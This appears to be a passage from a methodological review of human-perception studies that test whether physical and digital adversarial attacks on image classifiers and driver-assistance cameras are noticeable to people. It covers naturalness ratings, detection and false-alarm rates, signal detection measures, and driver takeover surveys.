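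About 60% of participants said the normal cone was a valid traffic cone, and about as many said so of the altered one. Fewer said so of the two broken cones. Participants were also asked to pick the cone with the most anomalous shape or say there was no anomaly. They chose one of the broken cones or "no anomaly" most often, and the altered cone least often in every scene.

The 60% for the normal cone is a problem for the first result. The researchers suggest that the colour and shading of the drawn cones did not match the photographs. If 40% of people reject any cone in such a picture for reasons unrelated to its shape, the question is not very sensitive to shape. The second question is better evidence because people were told to look for an odd shape and still pointed to the ordinary broken cone. This supports the claim that the altered cone looks natural, at least in a still picture, but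 it doesn't establish what drivers would notice on the road.

### "Which one is altered?"

The questions so far allow an artifact to be visible as long as it looks normal. The natural test of an imperceptible change is to show people the altered picture next to the original. Dutta and Zhang (2025) did this in *IAP* for a patch they call invisible. Their program looks for a part of the image where the classifier is easy to mislead and texture hides changes well, then adjusts the brightness of the original pixels there without changing their basic colour. The patch covers 14% of the picture, which would be very large for an ordinary sticker.

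The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of pictures, ten with the new patch and ten with a patch of ordinary digital noise, and chose one of four answers: the left picture is adversarial, the right one is, both look clean, or both look adversarial. They identified the altered picture in 94.5% of the noise pairs, but in 4.2% of the pairs with the new patch.

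This is strong evidence for those pictures. The participants knew what to look for, which should make them better at it than the public, and their success with the noise patch shows that they were paying attention. But the 4.2% depends on both what people could see and how willing they were to pick a picture. Someone who sees no difference and has to choose between left and right will be correct half the time, and random guessing among four answers would be correct 25% of the time. Because 4.2% is far below both, most people must have declined to pick either picture, presumably because both looked clean to them.

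Every pair of pictures in Dutta and Zhang's study contained an altered one, so we don't know how people would have answered if both had been clean. A few participants said that both pictures in a pair were adversarial, which the researchers attributed to suspicion that built up over repeated comparisons.

The pictures were also digital and only 224 pixels square. The method designs each patch to blend into a specific spot in a specific photograph. For a physical test, the team instead started from a picture of a sticker, printed the resulting patches and photographed them on five kinds of object. These patches fooled the classifier 70% of the time, but stickers are visible, and the 28 participants did not judge the printed versions. The 4.2% figure applies only to the digital patches, so it doesn't contradict the general rule that physical attacks are visible.

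### PAN, a shared test for cars

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers had invented one of the attacks being tested, and theirs came out ahead. This can happen without bad faith, because the inventors know how to get the best out of their own method, choose the rivals and the examples, and tend to ask about the quality their method was designed for. But it makes the scores hard to compare across papers or take at face value.

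To get around this, Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, which puts attacks by different teams on the same car in the same scenes. All the images come from CARLA, a driving simulator. Two of the car's seven versions are harmless. One is clean, and the other has an ordinary painted design, since many attacks claim to resemble car paint. The other five versions carry the team's reproductions of attacks from earlier papers (CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS).

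They rendered each version against two backgrounds, at two light levels, and from eight vertical angles, four horizontal angles and three distances. This made 384 pictures of each version and 2,688 in all. Most of the other studies used no more than a few dozen pictures, though AdvCam's used 355.

The 126 participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. Each looked at 320 pictures on a 16-inch screen while an eye tracker recorded their gaze about 60 times a second. After viewing each picture for 2.5 seconds, they rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. The session took up to 35 minutes, with a warm-up and short breaks. Each picture received about 15 ratings, and at least ten remained after quality checks. The average of those remaining ratings is the picture's mean opinion score.

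The clean car averaged 3.93 for naturalness, and the most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. AdvCam and DAS scored lower still, although their inventors had presented them as more natural than other attacks. MeshAdv's higher score is a little odd, because its inventors had not asked about naturalness in their study.

The main finding is a large gap, 1.16 points on a five-point scale. This is the gap for the best of five attacks, averaged over hundreds of views, and the ratings varied a good deal with light, angle and distance. The clean car scored a full point below the maximum, probably because everything in a simulator looks slightly artificial. That affects all seven versions, so the comparison between them should be fair, but the gap in real photographs could be larger or smaller. The team also tested attacks designed against ten different recognition models and found no sign that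 the choice of model affected how natural the car looked (p = 0.717).

In interviews after the experiment, some participants said they were unsure when two levels seemed equally right. Others said they had worked out a vague standard for each level as they went along. So a rating of 3 didn't have a fixed meaning, and it partly depended on what else the person had seen. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of individual uncertainty, but it doesn't remove influences they all share, such as the mix of pictures in the session.

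### What the eye tracker adds

Li and colleagues mapped where people looked in each picture and found that ratings were lower when people looked more at the car. This link is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Ratings were also lower when people's gaze was more concentrated in one place, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05).

The team suggests that an attack might look more natural if its pattern steered people's gaze away from the car. This assumes that looking at the car causes the low rating, but it seems at least as likely that people look at the car because it seems unnatural. The participants knew they were about to rate naturalness, so they may have searched for something wrong and looked at it once they found it. If so, a pattern that steered their gaze elsewhere would leave the car looking just as strange to anyone who did look at it.

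### Why AdvCam did well in one study and badly in the other

AdvCam's images convinced people in 80.7% of choices in its own study, but in PAN it scored below 2.77 out of 5, more than a point lower than a clean car and also lower than UPC. Both results can be right because the studies differ in many ways.

The most important difference is in the pictures. Duan and colleagues fitted each pattern to one photograph and copied its look from another photo of the same kind of thing. They also increased the strength of the attack only until it worked, so no pattern was more conspicuous than it needed to be. In PAN, the pattern on the car's body came from a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu. Li and colleagues didn't have the original image, so they used a similar one from the internet. AdvCam's physical tests also used Pikachu, but as a logo on a sports jersey, where it makes much more sense.

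The choice of Pikachu alone explains only a little of the gap. Li and colleagues tried ten pictures as the basis for these patterns and found that a cat looked most natural. Replacing Pikachu with the cat improved AdvCam's score by 6.01%, or at most 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Putting any unrelated picture on a car probably matters more. The team confirmed in another study that the relation in meaning between the car and the picture affects how natural people find the result.

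Scores also depend on which answers people can choose from. Suppose 80% of people would give a picture 3 out of 5 and the rest would give it 2. Its average would be 2.8, about the same as the best attack in PAN. If the people who gave it a 3 would call it "natural and realistic" when they had only two choices, the same picture would score 80%, about the same as AdvCam in its own study. This is only an illustration, since no one has tested the two formats on the same pictures, but it shows that the numbers can't be converted into each other.

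Participants' judgments of a picture also depend on the other pictures they see. In AdvCam's study, nearly a third of the pictures contained a garish patch, and a backpack with an unusual texture may look fine by comparison. In PAN, people repeatedly saw the same car without any pattern, which makes the pattern harder to accept and gives the ratings a reference point that AdvCam's study lacked.

PAN provides better evidence on whether AdvCam can make a car look ordinary, because it tested cars and included clean ones. AdvCam's own study is more relevant to whether the method can hide a change in a single photograph, though its main weakness is the lack of controls. Neither study tested the stained stop signs shown on the first page of the AdvCam paper, which are the examples closest to something a person might pass in the street.

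## How much does the design of a study change its result?

AdvCam did well in its inventors' study and badly in PAN, but the two studies differed in so many ways that it is hard to say how much each difference mattered. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a better test because it had students judge the same attacks under different conditions. They went from catching one attack almost every time to missing it most of the time. The results also show why the detection rate, the share of altered images that people flag, means little without the false alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that people flag by mistake.

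### The same attacks in three set-ups

Liu and colleagues reproduced 20 published attacks, half of them ordinary adversarial examples and half backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model or its training data so that the model later reacts to a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. The team applied the attacks to six standard image collections, including everyday photographs, house numbers and tiny pictures of traffic signs. All the changes were digital, and the team did not print any patterns or photograph any altered objects.

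Computer science students at the researchers' own institutions then checked the images, much as someone might inspect a dataset before trusting it. Each questionnaire had 20 items. The set-ups differed in what the students could compare:

- **Side by side:** students saw the original and the altered picture together and said whether the two looked identical. In a tenth of the pairs, they really were identical.
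- **With samples:** students saw three clean images from the same collection, then marked each test image as benign or suspicious. They never saw the original of a test image.
- **No reference:** students did the same task without the three samples.

The team collected 1,526 responses with 30,369 judgements, about a third of them in each set-up.

| | Side by side | With samples | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
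| Average detection rate | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| False alarm rate | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |
| Patches | 92.7% | 89.0% | about 90% |
| Changes to the whole image (filters, warps, overlays) | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
| One of these, a photo filter | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
| Another, a slight warp (WaNet) | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |

Students spotted patches about 90% of the time, no matter what they had to compare them with. A patch has sharp edges and colours that don't belong to the picture, so people can spot it without seeing the original.

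The photo filter, by contrast, shifts the colours of the whole picture, as people often do before posting a photo on Instagram. The shift is obvious next to the original, but when the original isn't shown, the picture just looks like a photo with a filter, and about two thirds of students accepted it.

Part of that drop may come from the question, though. In the side-by-side set-up, students were asked only whether two pictures differed, while in the others they were asked whether one picture was suspicious. A student could easily notice a filter and find it harmless. Comparing the set-up with samples to the one with no reference is cleaner, because the question stayed the same and only the three sample images were removed.

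### What carries over to physical objects

The percentages don't carry over to physical attacks. Liu and colleagues showed every picture at 200 by 200 pixels, and many were enlarged from much smaller images. A 4-by-4-pixel square is conspicuous in a picture 32 pixels wide, but a sticker on a real sign is one mark among many in a street. Their data showed a hint of this, as small patches were harder to spot in the larger photographs. Noise was also easier to see on plain backgrounds than in busy scenes, which probably holds for printed patterns too.

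Having something to compare with should matter here too. People in the street almost never see an altered object next to an unaltered version, so a side-by-side test is stricter than real life. An attack that passes the test is very well hidden, though pedestrians may also fail to notice one that doesn't pass.

The object determines which of the other two set-ups is closer to real life. Most adults have seen thousands of stop signs, so they are in roughly the same position as the students with samples. Murals, T-shirt prints and painted cars have no standard version, so anyone judging those is closer to having no reference. Even then, the students knew they were looking for suspicious images, and most people on a street are not looking for them.

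### Sensitivity and the readiness to say "suspicious"

When Liu and colleagues removed the sample images, detection rose from 62.2% to 67.9%. They had expected people with no reference to be the weakest judges, but concluded from the rise that this was wrong. Based on their results, they also rejected the claim that attacks tend to escape novices who don't know the dataset.

But the false alarm rate nearly doubled at the same time. Someone who marked every picture as suspicious would catch every attack without seeing any difference between altered and clean pictures, so a higher detection rate can just mean that people said "suspicious" more often.

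Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a viewer can tell altered pictures from clean ones and how readily the viewer calls a picture suspicious. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a quantity in the viewer's mind that varies from trial to trial, which here would be how odd a picture seems. Altered pictures seem odder on average, but some clean pictures look strange and some altered ones look fine. The viewer says "suspicious" when the oddness passes a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both detection and false alarms, so a viewer can catch more attacks with fewer false alarms only by seeing the difference better.

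Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average oddness of altered and clean pictures, measured in standard deviations. For tasks where people judge one item at a time, a handout from the University of Birmingham gives the formula:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell altered from clean. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, a d′ of 2 corresponds to 93% detection and 31% false alarms.

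The statistic c measures the threshold and equals minus half the sum of the two z values. It is above zero when people are reluctant to say "suspicious" and below zero when they are eager to.

| | With samples | No reference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| False alarm rate | 12.46% | 23.70% |
| z(detection rate) | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.15 | −0.72 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.46 | 1.18 |
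| Threshold, c | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Students with no reference therefore caught more of the altered images but were worse at telling them from clean ones. If they had only become more willing to say "suspicious", with d′ still at 1.46, a false alarm rate of 23.70% would have come with a detection rate of about 77%, instead of the 67.9% they reached.

Liu and colleagues are right that people without clean samples "tend to get more aggressive" and raise more false alarms. But their original expectation, that these people would be the weakest judges, fits the data better than their revised one.

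Their claim about novices holds if the attacker only cares whether a given image gets flagged. Such an attacker gains nothing from facing novices, but the defender gets many more false alarms. Suppose an attacker altered 100 pictures in a collection of 10,000. At these rates, students with samples would catch about 62 of them and wrongly flag about 1,230 clean pictures. Students with no reference would catch about 68 and wrongly flag about 2,350. People who raise that many false alarms may soon stop flagging pictures at all.

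These values of d′ are approximate because they come from averages over many attacks, image collections and students. Detection rates for single attacks ran from under 20% to 99%, and averaging such different rates tends to understate d′. The fall in d′ without samples also varies by attack. Students detected the most obvious attack, a square patch, 99.1% of the time with samples and 98.6% without. Combined with the overall false alarm rates, these give a d′ of 3.52 with samples and 2.91 without. For the slight warp, d′ is 0.23 with samples and 0.27 without, so students could barely tell it from a clean image in either case. They flagged the warp almost twice as often when they had no samples, but nearly all of that rise came from a lower threshold for flagging an image.

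The formula also assumes that oddness varies as much among altered pictures as among clean ones. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect. Researchers can't test it with yes-or-no answers, but they can with ratings, because each step on a rating scale acts as a separate threshold.

Stanislaw and Todorov warn that subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate still mixes people's sensitivity with their readiness to say yes, and so does the share of correct answers. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) also prefers d′ and c to the share of correct answers in studies of doctored face photographs.

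### The clean pictures

Detection rates need clean controls as much as ratings do, because the false alarm rate varies widely between kinds of picture. One of Liu and colleagues' collections, MNIST-M, consists of handwritten digits on top of scraps of photographs. These images look so strange that students with no reference flagged 48.8% of the clean ones. They flagged fewer than 5.5% of the clean images from ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. If people flagged an attack half the time in both collections, d′ would be about 0.03 on MNIST-M, making the attack practically undetectable, and at least 1.6 on ImageNet.

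*SCOOTER* shows how much the altered pictures in a session can shift the ratings of real ones. Participants rated real and altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and each group saw only one kind of attack. Every group's real photographs were drawn at random from the same pool, but they averaged 1.03 in the group that saw the most garish recolouring and 0.59 in the group that saw the subtlest attack. The group that saw the subtlest attack also spent longer on each picture, averaging 8.3 seconds compared with 5.9.

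Obvious fakes probably make everything else look real, while subtle ones probably make people doubt genuine photographs too. Researchers therefore can't reuse another study's score for unaltered photographs.

### Telling people what to look for

An image-scaling attack hides a second picture inside a large one, and the hidden picture appears only when software shrinks the file. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) used this attack to test what people notice before and after they hear about it. They showed 78 people, mostly computing students, some of the training pictures for a program that sorts cats from dogs, and asked why the program was performing badly. All of these pictures contained the attack, in an exaggerated form that left visible dots.

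Most participants blamed the training pictures, but only two said that someone had tampered with them, and five more mentioned the noise. The rest suggested explanations such as dogs with too many cat features. When the researchers later asked whether they had considered an attack, 38 people (48.72%) said yes. Some may have thought of it without writing it down, but people can easily misremember having been suspicious once an attack has been explained to them.

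After the explanation, participants looked at three attacked and four clean pictures. On average, 57.29% flagged an attacked picture and 37.11% flagged a clean one, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. So even people who knew what kind of change to look for did only a little better than chance. Kelly and colleagues showed no clean pictures in the first part, so there is no way to tell whether the explanation made people better at spotting attacks or only more willing to flag any picture.

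Training can help people tell real images from AI-generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026), analysts learned five categories of flaws in AI-generated pictures. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while c changed by only −0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.230). These weren't adversarial images, but the result matters for any study that shows participants examples of an attack first, because such a study measures trained observers.

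*SCOOTER* recruited participants with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", had them read an illustrated guide to common edits, and required them to pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. This is a reasonable way to test whether a change is imperceptible, since the best evidence comes from people who are trying hard to see it. It provides little evidence about whether someone who isn't looking for the change would notice it.

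To learn what unsuspecting people notice, researchers have to hide the purpose of the study. For *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), which concerns shadows that mislead lane-detection software, the team recruited 60 people and told them that the study was about driving videos in different weather. Afterwards, the team asked whether they had worked out the real purpose and excluded those who had. This keeps suspicious participants from distorting the result, but if some people guessed the purpose because they noticed the odd shadows, excluding them makes the attack look stealthier than it was.

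Another way is to ask an open question. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested an umbrella with a pattern that misleads automatic target-tracking systems. Researchers showed 200 people a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd. Of these, 65 (32.5%) noticed the person with the umbrella and 19 (9.5%) paid special attention. Both figures depend on how many people would notice someone with any umbrella, so it was sensible to include eight ordinary umbrellas in the study. This method comes much closer than a naturalness rating to testing whether an object is inconspicuous, though people watching a video still pay more attention than most passers-by.

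### Who takes part

Liu and colleagues chose computer science students because they resemble the people who would check a dataset at work. For a patch on a road sign, the relevant observers are drivers, pedestrians and road crews of all ages. Dutta and Zhang's machine-learning sample and PAN's campus sample are also far from that mix. The *SCOOTER* sample was wider, but its median age was only 29, and the team screened out people with colour blindness, who might miss some recoloured objects in real life.

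Expertise could raise or lower detection rates, because experts know what to look for but may also be more careful about accusing a clean picture. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people who had only just heard of image-scaling attacks caught more of the attacked pictures than people who already knew about them, but they also flagged more clean ones. The groups seem to have differed more in how readily they flagged a picture than in how well they could tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Detection rates alone would wrongly make the newcomers look like better judges.

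### Careless participants

Liu and colleagues originally planned to run their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They paid 50 cents for each of 200 side-by-side questionnaires and accepted only workers with approval ratings above 95%. In each questionnaire, they planted two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers said "different" close to 50% of the time for both kinds of pair, so they were more or less answering at random. The team stopped using the platform and used students instead.

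Without the planted pairs, the random answers would have been hard to notice. The team would have measured a detection rate of about 50%, which would have seemed plausible for a fairly stealthy attack. Random answers make any attack look harder to spot than it is, so careless participants tend to help researchers who want to show that their attack is stealthy.

Other researchers have had more success with the same platform. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) reports about 138,000 trials in which 50 Mechanical Turk workers said whether two pictures were completely identical. The researchers estimated false detections as well as true ones and corrected for bias. For changes of one small size, accuracy was 51%. Workers who couldn't see the change and workers who clicked at random would both score about 50%, so a result like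 this is convincing only if the same workers do well when the change is obvious.

Online studies can lose many people to such checks. In the first *SCOOTER* experiment, the team invited 128 people and kept 74. Seventeen failed a colour vision test, 16 failed the comprehension check, five failed hidden attention checks, and 16 dropped out for other reasons. All of them had reported normal colour vision when they signed up. The team suspects that some weren't paying attention, because many didn't choose "I don't see a digit" when there was none.

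Supervised participants also give some unreliable ratings. Li and colleagues removed three people from PAN who had given the same score to more than 80% of the pictures, then dropped the ratings that agreed least with everyone else's. This raised the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters where 1 is perfect agreement, from 0.22 to 0.34. Some of that gain is automatic, because removing the ratings that disagree most raises agreement. Agreement was still low, so the averages in PAN are much more reliable than any one person's ratings.

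### The wording and the view

According to PAN's supplement, Li and colleagues guided participants to judge whether a picture was "natural and beautiful", on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". People may therefore have marked down a paint job that was ugly but ordinary. The finding that clean cars scored far higher than attacked ones still holds, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret.

PAN's side study on cars and pictures also shows that the wording of a question can change the result. Li and colleagues split 28 people into two groups and had both compare the same ten pictures, two at a time. One group chose which picture would look more natural attached to a car, and preferred the cat, the dog and Pikachu. The other chose which picture looked more natural in itself, and preferred the flower, the bird and the cat. In interviews, participants said they had thought more about what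 the pictures meant when the question mentioned a car.

Viewing conditions matter even more. In PAN, cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. The viewing angle also made a clear difference, but the choice between two backgrounds did not (p = 0.588). Li and colleagues improved naturalness by up to 34.73% by changing only such conditions, compared with at most 8.09% by replacing the picture on which an attack was based.

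A rise of 34.73% would take PAN's most natural attack from 2.77 to about 3.73, close to the clean car's 3.93. The clean car would probably score higher from a flattering angle too, so a real gap would remain. But a researcher who compared a well-chosen photo of an attack with an average score for clean cars could make that gap almost disappear.

Comparing all the attacks from the same view doesn't fully solve the problem, because the choice of view can change which attack looks more natural. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at a distance of 10 metres, or at horizontal angles of 135° and 180° (p < 0.001).

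Li and colleagues propose a shorter test to prevent this, using ten pictures of each attack taken from set angles. They chose the pictures so that the ranking would match the one from the full dataset. Their test fixes the distance at 5 metres because, they argue, any distance would give the same result, but this seems to conflict with their own finding about 10 metres. Including several distances would be safer for an object that people walk or drive towards.

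### What a study needs to report

A reader can interpret a study of stealth only if the researchers report at least:

- the exact question, the possible answers, and what participants knew about attacks before they answered;
- the scores for clean pictures from the same session, or the false alarm rate if people gave yes-or-no answers;
- what else participants saw, including the share of altered pictures and whether the originals were visible;
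- the distances, angles and lighting, and how the researchers chose them;
- how many people took part, who they were, how many the researchers excluded, and why.

*SCOOTER* also recommends reporting participants' pay, the time they spent, and both the average and the spread of their ratings. Releasing the pictures and individual answers is even better, because other researchers can then calculate d′ for each attack. The published averages in *Hide and Seek* allow only a rough estimate of d′.

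A small study can find no significant difference between altered and clean pictures even when the attack is obvious, yet researchers sometimes conclude from such a result that the two look alike. *SCOOTER* instead uses an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large a gap would be negligible and then have to show that the real gap is smaller. It sets the limit at 0.2 points on its scale from −2 to +2, because the average rating of clean pictures varied by about that much across repeated random draws of 50 people from its first three experiments. None of the six attacks passed, and even the subtlest one scored 1.11 points below the real photographs shown with it.

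The team found that 50 usable participants were enough for stable averages. They estimated that a full study would cost about £215, including payments to the people they screened out.

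## Do drivers notice, and do they take over?

Most people in the studies so far were asked to judge pictures. Someone supervising a partly automated car passes a road sign in a few seconds, has traffic to watch, and can step in if something looks wrong. Researchers who study drivers therefore ask whether people notice an altered object from behind the wheel, and whether they take over from the automated system before it does any harm.

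How closely a driver has to watch the road depends on the car's level of automation, as defined by the engineering society SAE. A Level 2 car can steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. In a Level 3 car, the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. An adversarial artifact causes trouble at both levels, because a system that misreads a sign usually detects no fault and so gives no warning.

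### The steps from seeing to acting

A driver has to complete four steps to take over because of how an object looks, and the attack can succeed if any step fails.

| Step | What the driver has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| See | Look at the object while it is in view | The driver is watching other traffic or the dashboard |
| Find it odd | Tell it apart from ordinary objects of its kind | It looks like dirt, a shadow or an old sign |
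| Suspect trouble | Expect the car to misread it | The driver assumes that the car sees what people see |
| Act in time | Take control before the car does harm | Too little time is left |

A driver can suspect trouble without thinking of an attacker. One who thinks "the camera might not cope with that dirt" will take over just as readily as one who suspects sabotage. The third step is therefore a little easier than suspecting tampering, but the driver still needs some idea of how the car can fail.

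Drivers can also take over without going through these steps. Some grab the controls at every junction because they don't trust the car. Others never look closely at the sign but notice that the car isn't slowing down. A takeover doesn't show that the driver noticed the artifact, so a study has to separate reactions to the object from reactions to the car.

### Dirt on the road

In 2021, security researchers showed how to mislead lane centring, the feature that steers a car along the middle of its lane. They designed a printed strip, 5.4 metres wide and at least 24 metres long, that looks like a road repair with dirty white stains. In simulations that used recorded drives, the strip pushed the car dangerously far off course in about 0.9 seconds on average.

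The team took 2.5 seconds as the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver who waits for the car to swerve will usually be too late. In a driving simulator study where the automation failed without warning, few of the people who had two seconds before a hazard got past it safely. The driver's best chance is to notice that the road looks wrong and take over before the car swerves, so the patch's appearance matters a great deal for this attack.

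To find out how many people would take over, the team recruited 100 people with driving experience through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 79% of whom had used some kind of lane centring. Participants imagined the system was driving and saw a series of views from the driver's seat, at 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 seconds before the attack would succeed. The last view comes just before the car starts to swerve. For each view, they said whether they would take over to avoid danger.

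The researchers described the study as a survey about road surfaces such as patches and scratches, and didn't mention attacks. They tested three versions of the patch with different stealth weights. The highest weight, λ = 10⁻², produced the faintest stains, and the lowest, λ = 10⁻⁴, produced the densest. All three versions still misled the software in at least 97.5% of simulated cases. Participants also saw a plain patch with no stains as a control.

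Even with the densest stains, fewer than 25% of participants said they would take over before the car began to swerve. At 2.5 and 3 seconds, when a driver could still prevent the harm, fewer than 20% said so. For the two fainter versions, it was under 15% at those times, about the same as for the plain patch.

The plain patch is a good control for the stains, but comparing against it doesn't show how people react to the patch itself. The team accepted only participants who said they would not take over on the same road without a patch. This removed people who answered at random or distrusted lane centring altogether, but it also guaranteed a takeover rate of zero for the ordinary road. Some of the remaining participants still wanted to take over when they saw a clean patch of new-looking asphalt. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that faint stains add little suspicion to a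 patch that is already there.

Taking over in an imagined car also has no downside, and participants can study a still picture for as long as they like. Asking them about danger five times in a row may make them look for it. All of this probably raises the takeover rate, and so might the digitally inserted patches, which the researchers say may look less natural than real ones. The researchers expect even fewer takeovers on a highway, where the patch is farther away when the driver would have to decide. On the other hand, people who only imagine driving are in no danger if they leave the car in charge, which could lower the rate.

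The team also uses the last picture to argue that pedestrians wouldn't be suspicious, since it shows the patch from about seven metres, roughly as far away as someone on the pavement would be. More than 75% of participants didn't take over at that point. But they were answering a question about driving, and someone could find the patch very strange and still think the car would handle it.

### Seeing the marks but not the danger

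The low takeover rates could mean that people saw nothing odd, or that they saw something odd but didn't expect it to matter. Zhang, Chen and Xiong, in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), found evidence for the second explanation. They recruited 100 American car owners online and showed each one a clean stop sign, an altered stop sign, a clean road and a road with the dirty patch, without mentioning any tampering.

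Participants rated statements such as "I think this image shows a STOP sign" from 1 to 7. They then rated whether the car's AI would recognise the sign or the lane lines, and whether a person or the AI would drive through safely. Ratings were clearly lower for the altered objects (p < 0.001), so people saw a difference. That doesn't mean they spotted a manipulation, because someone can be a little less sure that a smeared sign is a stop sign without wondering how it got smeared.

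Participants generally trusted the AI less than themselves. They doubted that it would handle the altered stop sign as well as a person, but thought it would find the lane lines on the dirty road about as well as they could. On average, they leaned towards thinking the AI would cope with both the sign and the road, although researchers had designed both to defeat it.

Each participant then watched one of two 11-second videos of a simulated drive. In one, the dirty patch makes the car swerve into an oncoming truck. Of the 43 people who saw this video, 28 (65.1%) blamed an error or confusion in the AI, and 24 (55.8%) mentioned the condition of the road. Several mistook the patch for ice. These explanations are nearly right, since dirt on the road did confuse the AI, but they don't include the fact that someone put it there.

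In the other video, the car fails to recognise the altered stop sign and overshoots it. Of the 57 people who watched, 54 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign. Only three mentioned that the sign was malicious, and 25 didn't seem to understand why a person would need to take over. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the car's behaviour may have looked normal because many drivers overshoot stop signs. They also note that the size, angle and distance of the sign in the video may have made the alteration hard to see.

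When asked directly, participants did not believe that an intentional attack had caused either situation. They wanted to take over, more so after the dirty-road video, but by then they had watched the car hit a truck, and taking over could no longer prevent the crash.

A larger study, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), separates the visibility of an alteration from people's trust in the AI. It used pictures of 11 kinds of road sign, and each picture came in four versions: the original, one with digital noise that is hard to see, one with a visible physical attack, and one with scrambled pixels. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would recognise the sign, and that current AI would.

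| Version of the sign | Average rating, people and AI combined |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 |
| Faint digital noise | 6.16 |
| Visible physical attack | 6.15 |
| Scrambled pixels | 2.54 |

The 166 participants included in the analysis had no more doubts about the visibly attacked signs than about clean ones. They rated the AI slightly below themselves overall (5.18 against 5.33), but the gap did not depend on the kind of attack. People seem to assume that the car can read any sign they can read themselves, which fits an earlier study by the same group in which people overestimated an AI's ability to read one malicious stop sign.

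Garcia and colleagues call this overtrust, because current AI should misread every attacked sign. The participants may have been less mistaken than that suggests, since an attack that fools one classifier may not fool the system in a particular car. Fatigue may also have kept people from looking closely at the signs, as each of the two blocks had 88 similar pictures and the average session lasted 55 minutes. The team had already excluded 64 of 230 people, including 34 whom it suspected of using software to fill in the survey.

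If the finding holds, how odd an artifact looks has less bearing on how a driver responds. A conspicuous sticker gives the driver a reason to take over only if the driver thinks stickers can matter. This helps attackers with crude designs, and it means naturalness ratings may be poor predictors of takeovers.

### Moving pictures

Unlike a still picture on a screen, a driver's view moves, and movement can either hide a pattern or reveal it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared still and moving views in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. Their attack targets adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. It makes the system misjudge that distance by changing the camera's images inside the computer, within the area that shows the car in front.

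A driver could notice this change only on a dashboard screen that shows the camera's view, because there is no physical artifact to see through the windscreen. The study is still useful because the researchers put 30 people in the driver's seat of a real, parked car with the videos playing on its monitor. They asked whether participants saw anything abnormal that would prompt them to take control, then asked the same question about an enlarged frame from each video.

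For the two fainter versions of the attack, under 20% of participants would have taken over after seeing the enlarged frames, and none would have after watching the videos. More than 75% reacted to a patch of random noise in either format, which makes the zero more convincing because it shows that participants were willing to say yes. With 30 participants, though, a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The frames also differed from the videos in two ways, since they were both still and enlarged.

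The team also showed participants a picture of an earlier physical attack, a large patch on the back of a truck, and 80% said they would take over. This may be the clearest case of a visible artifact that drivers would act on. But the researchers describe no comparison picture of an ordinary truck or one with a loud advertisement, so it's unclear how much of the 80% is due to the pattern. They also report that 99% of participants would look at the monitor while driving. No fraction of 30 people rounds to 99%, so the percentages may contain errors.

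*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports a study in which 60 people watched simulated drives involving a physical attack. In the attack, sunlight passing through two slots in a canopy forms bright strips on the shaded road, and lane-detection software can mistake the strips for lane markings. Participants, who didn't know the study's real purpose, pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal.

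Participants missed the strips in 80% of trials on a clear day and in 85% on a wet road. In the clear-day video without an attack, they flagged something in 14% of trials. If those figures are comparable, the clear-day detection rate of 20% and false alarm rate of 14% give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.24, which means participants could barely tell the attacked road from the ordinary one.

The attack and control figures may not be fully comparable. The researchers counted key presses in the attack videos only while the strips were in view, but they counted any alert in the control. A longer period gives people more chances to raise a false alarm, so the control's false-alarm rate over a matching period could be lower. If it were 7%, d′ would be about 0.6, and the strips would still be hard to spot. There is no published control figure for the wet road.

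The car in the videos moved at only 8 to 10 km/h, which gave people far longer to examine the strips than most drivers would have. The car in the clear-day video would take about eleven seconds to cross a 30-metre pattern, compared with about two seconds at 35 mph. The road also had no other traffic. Both conditions should make the strips easier to notice, so the high miss rate is fairly strong evidence that they are inconspicuous, at least to the sample, 88% of whom were under 28.

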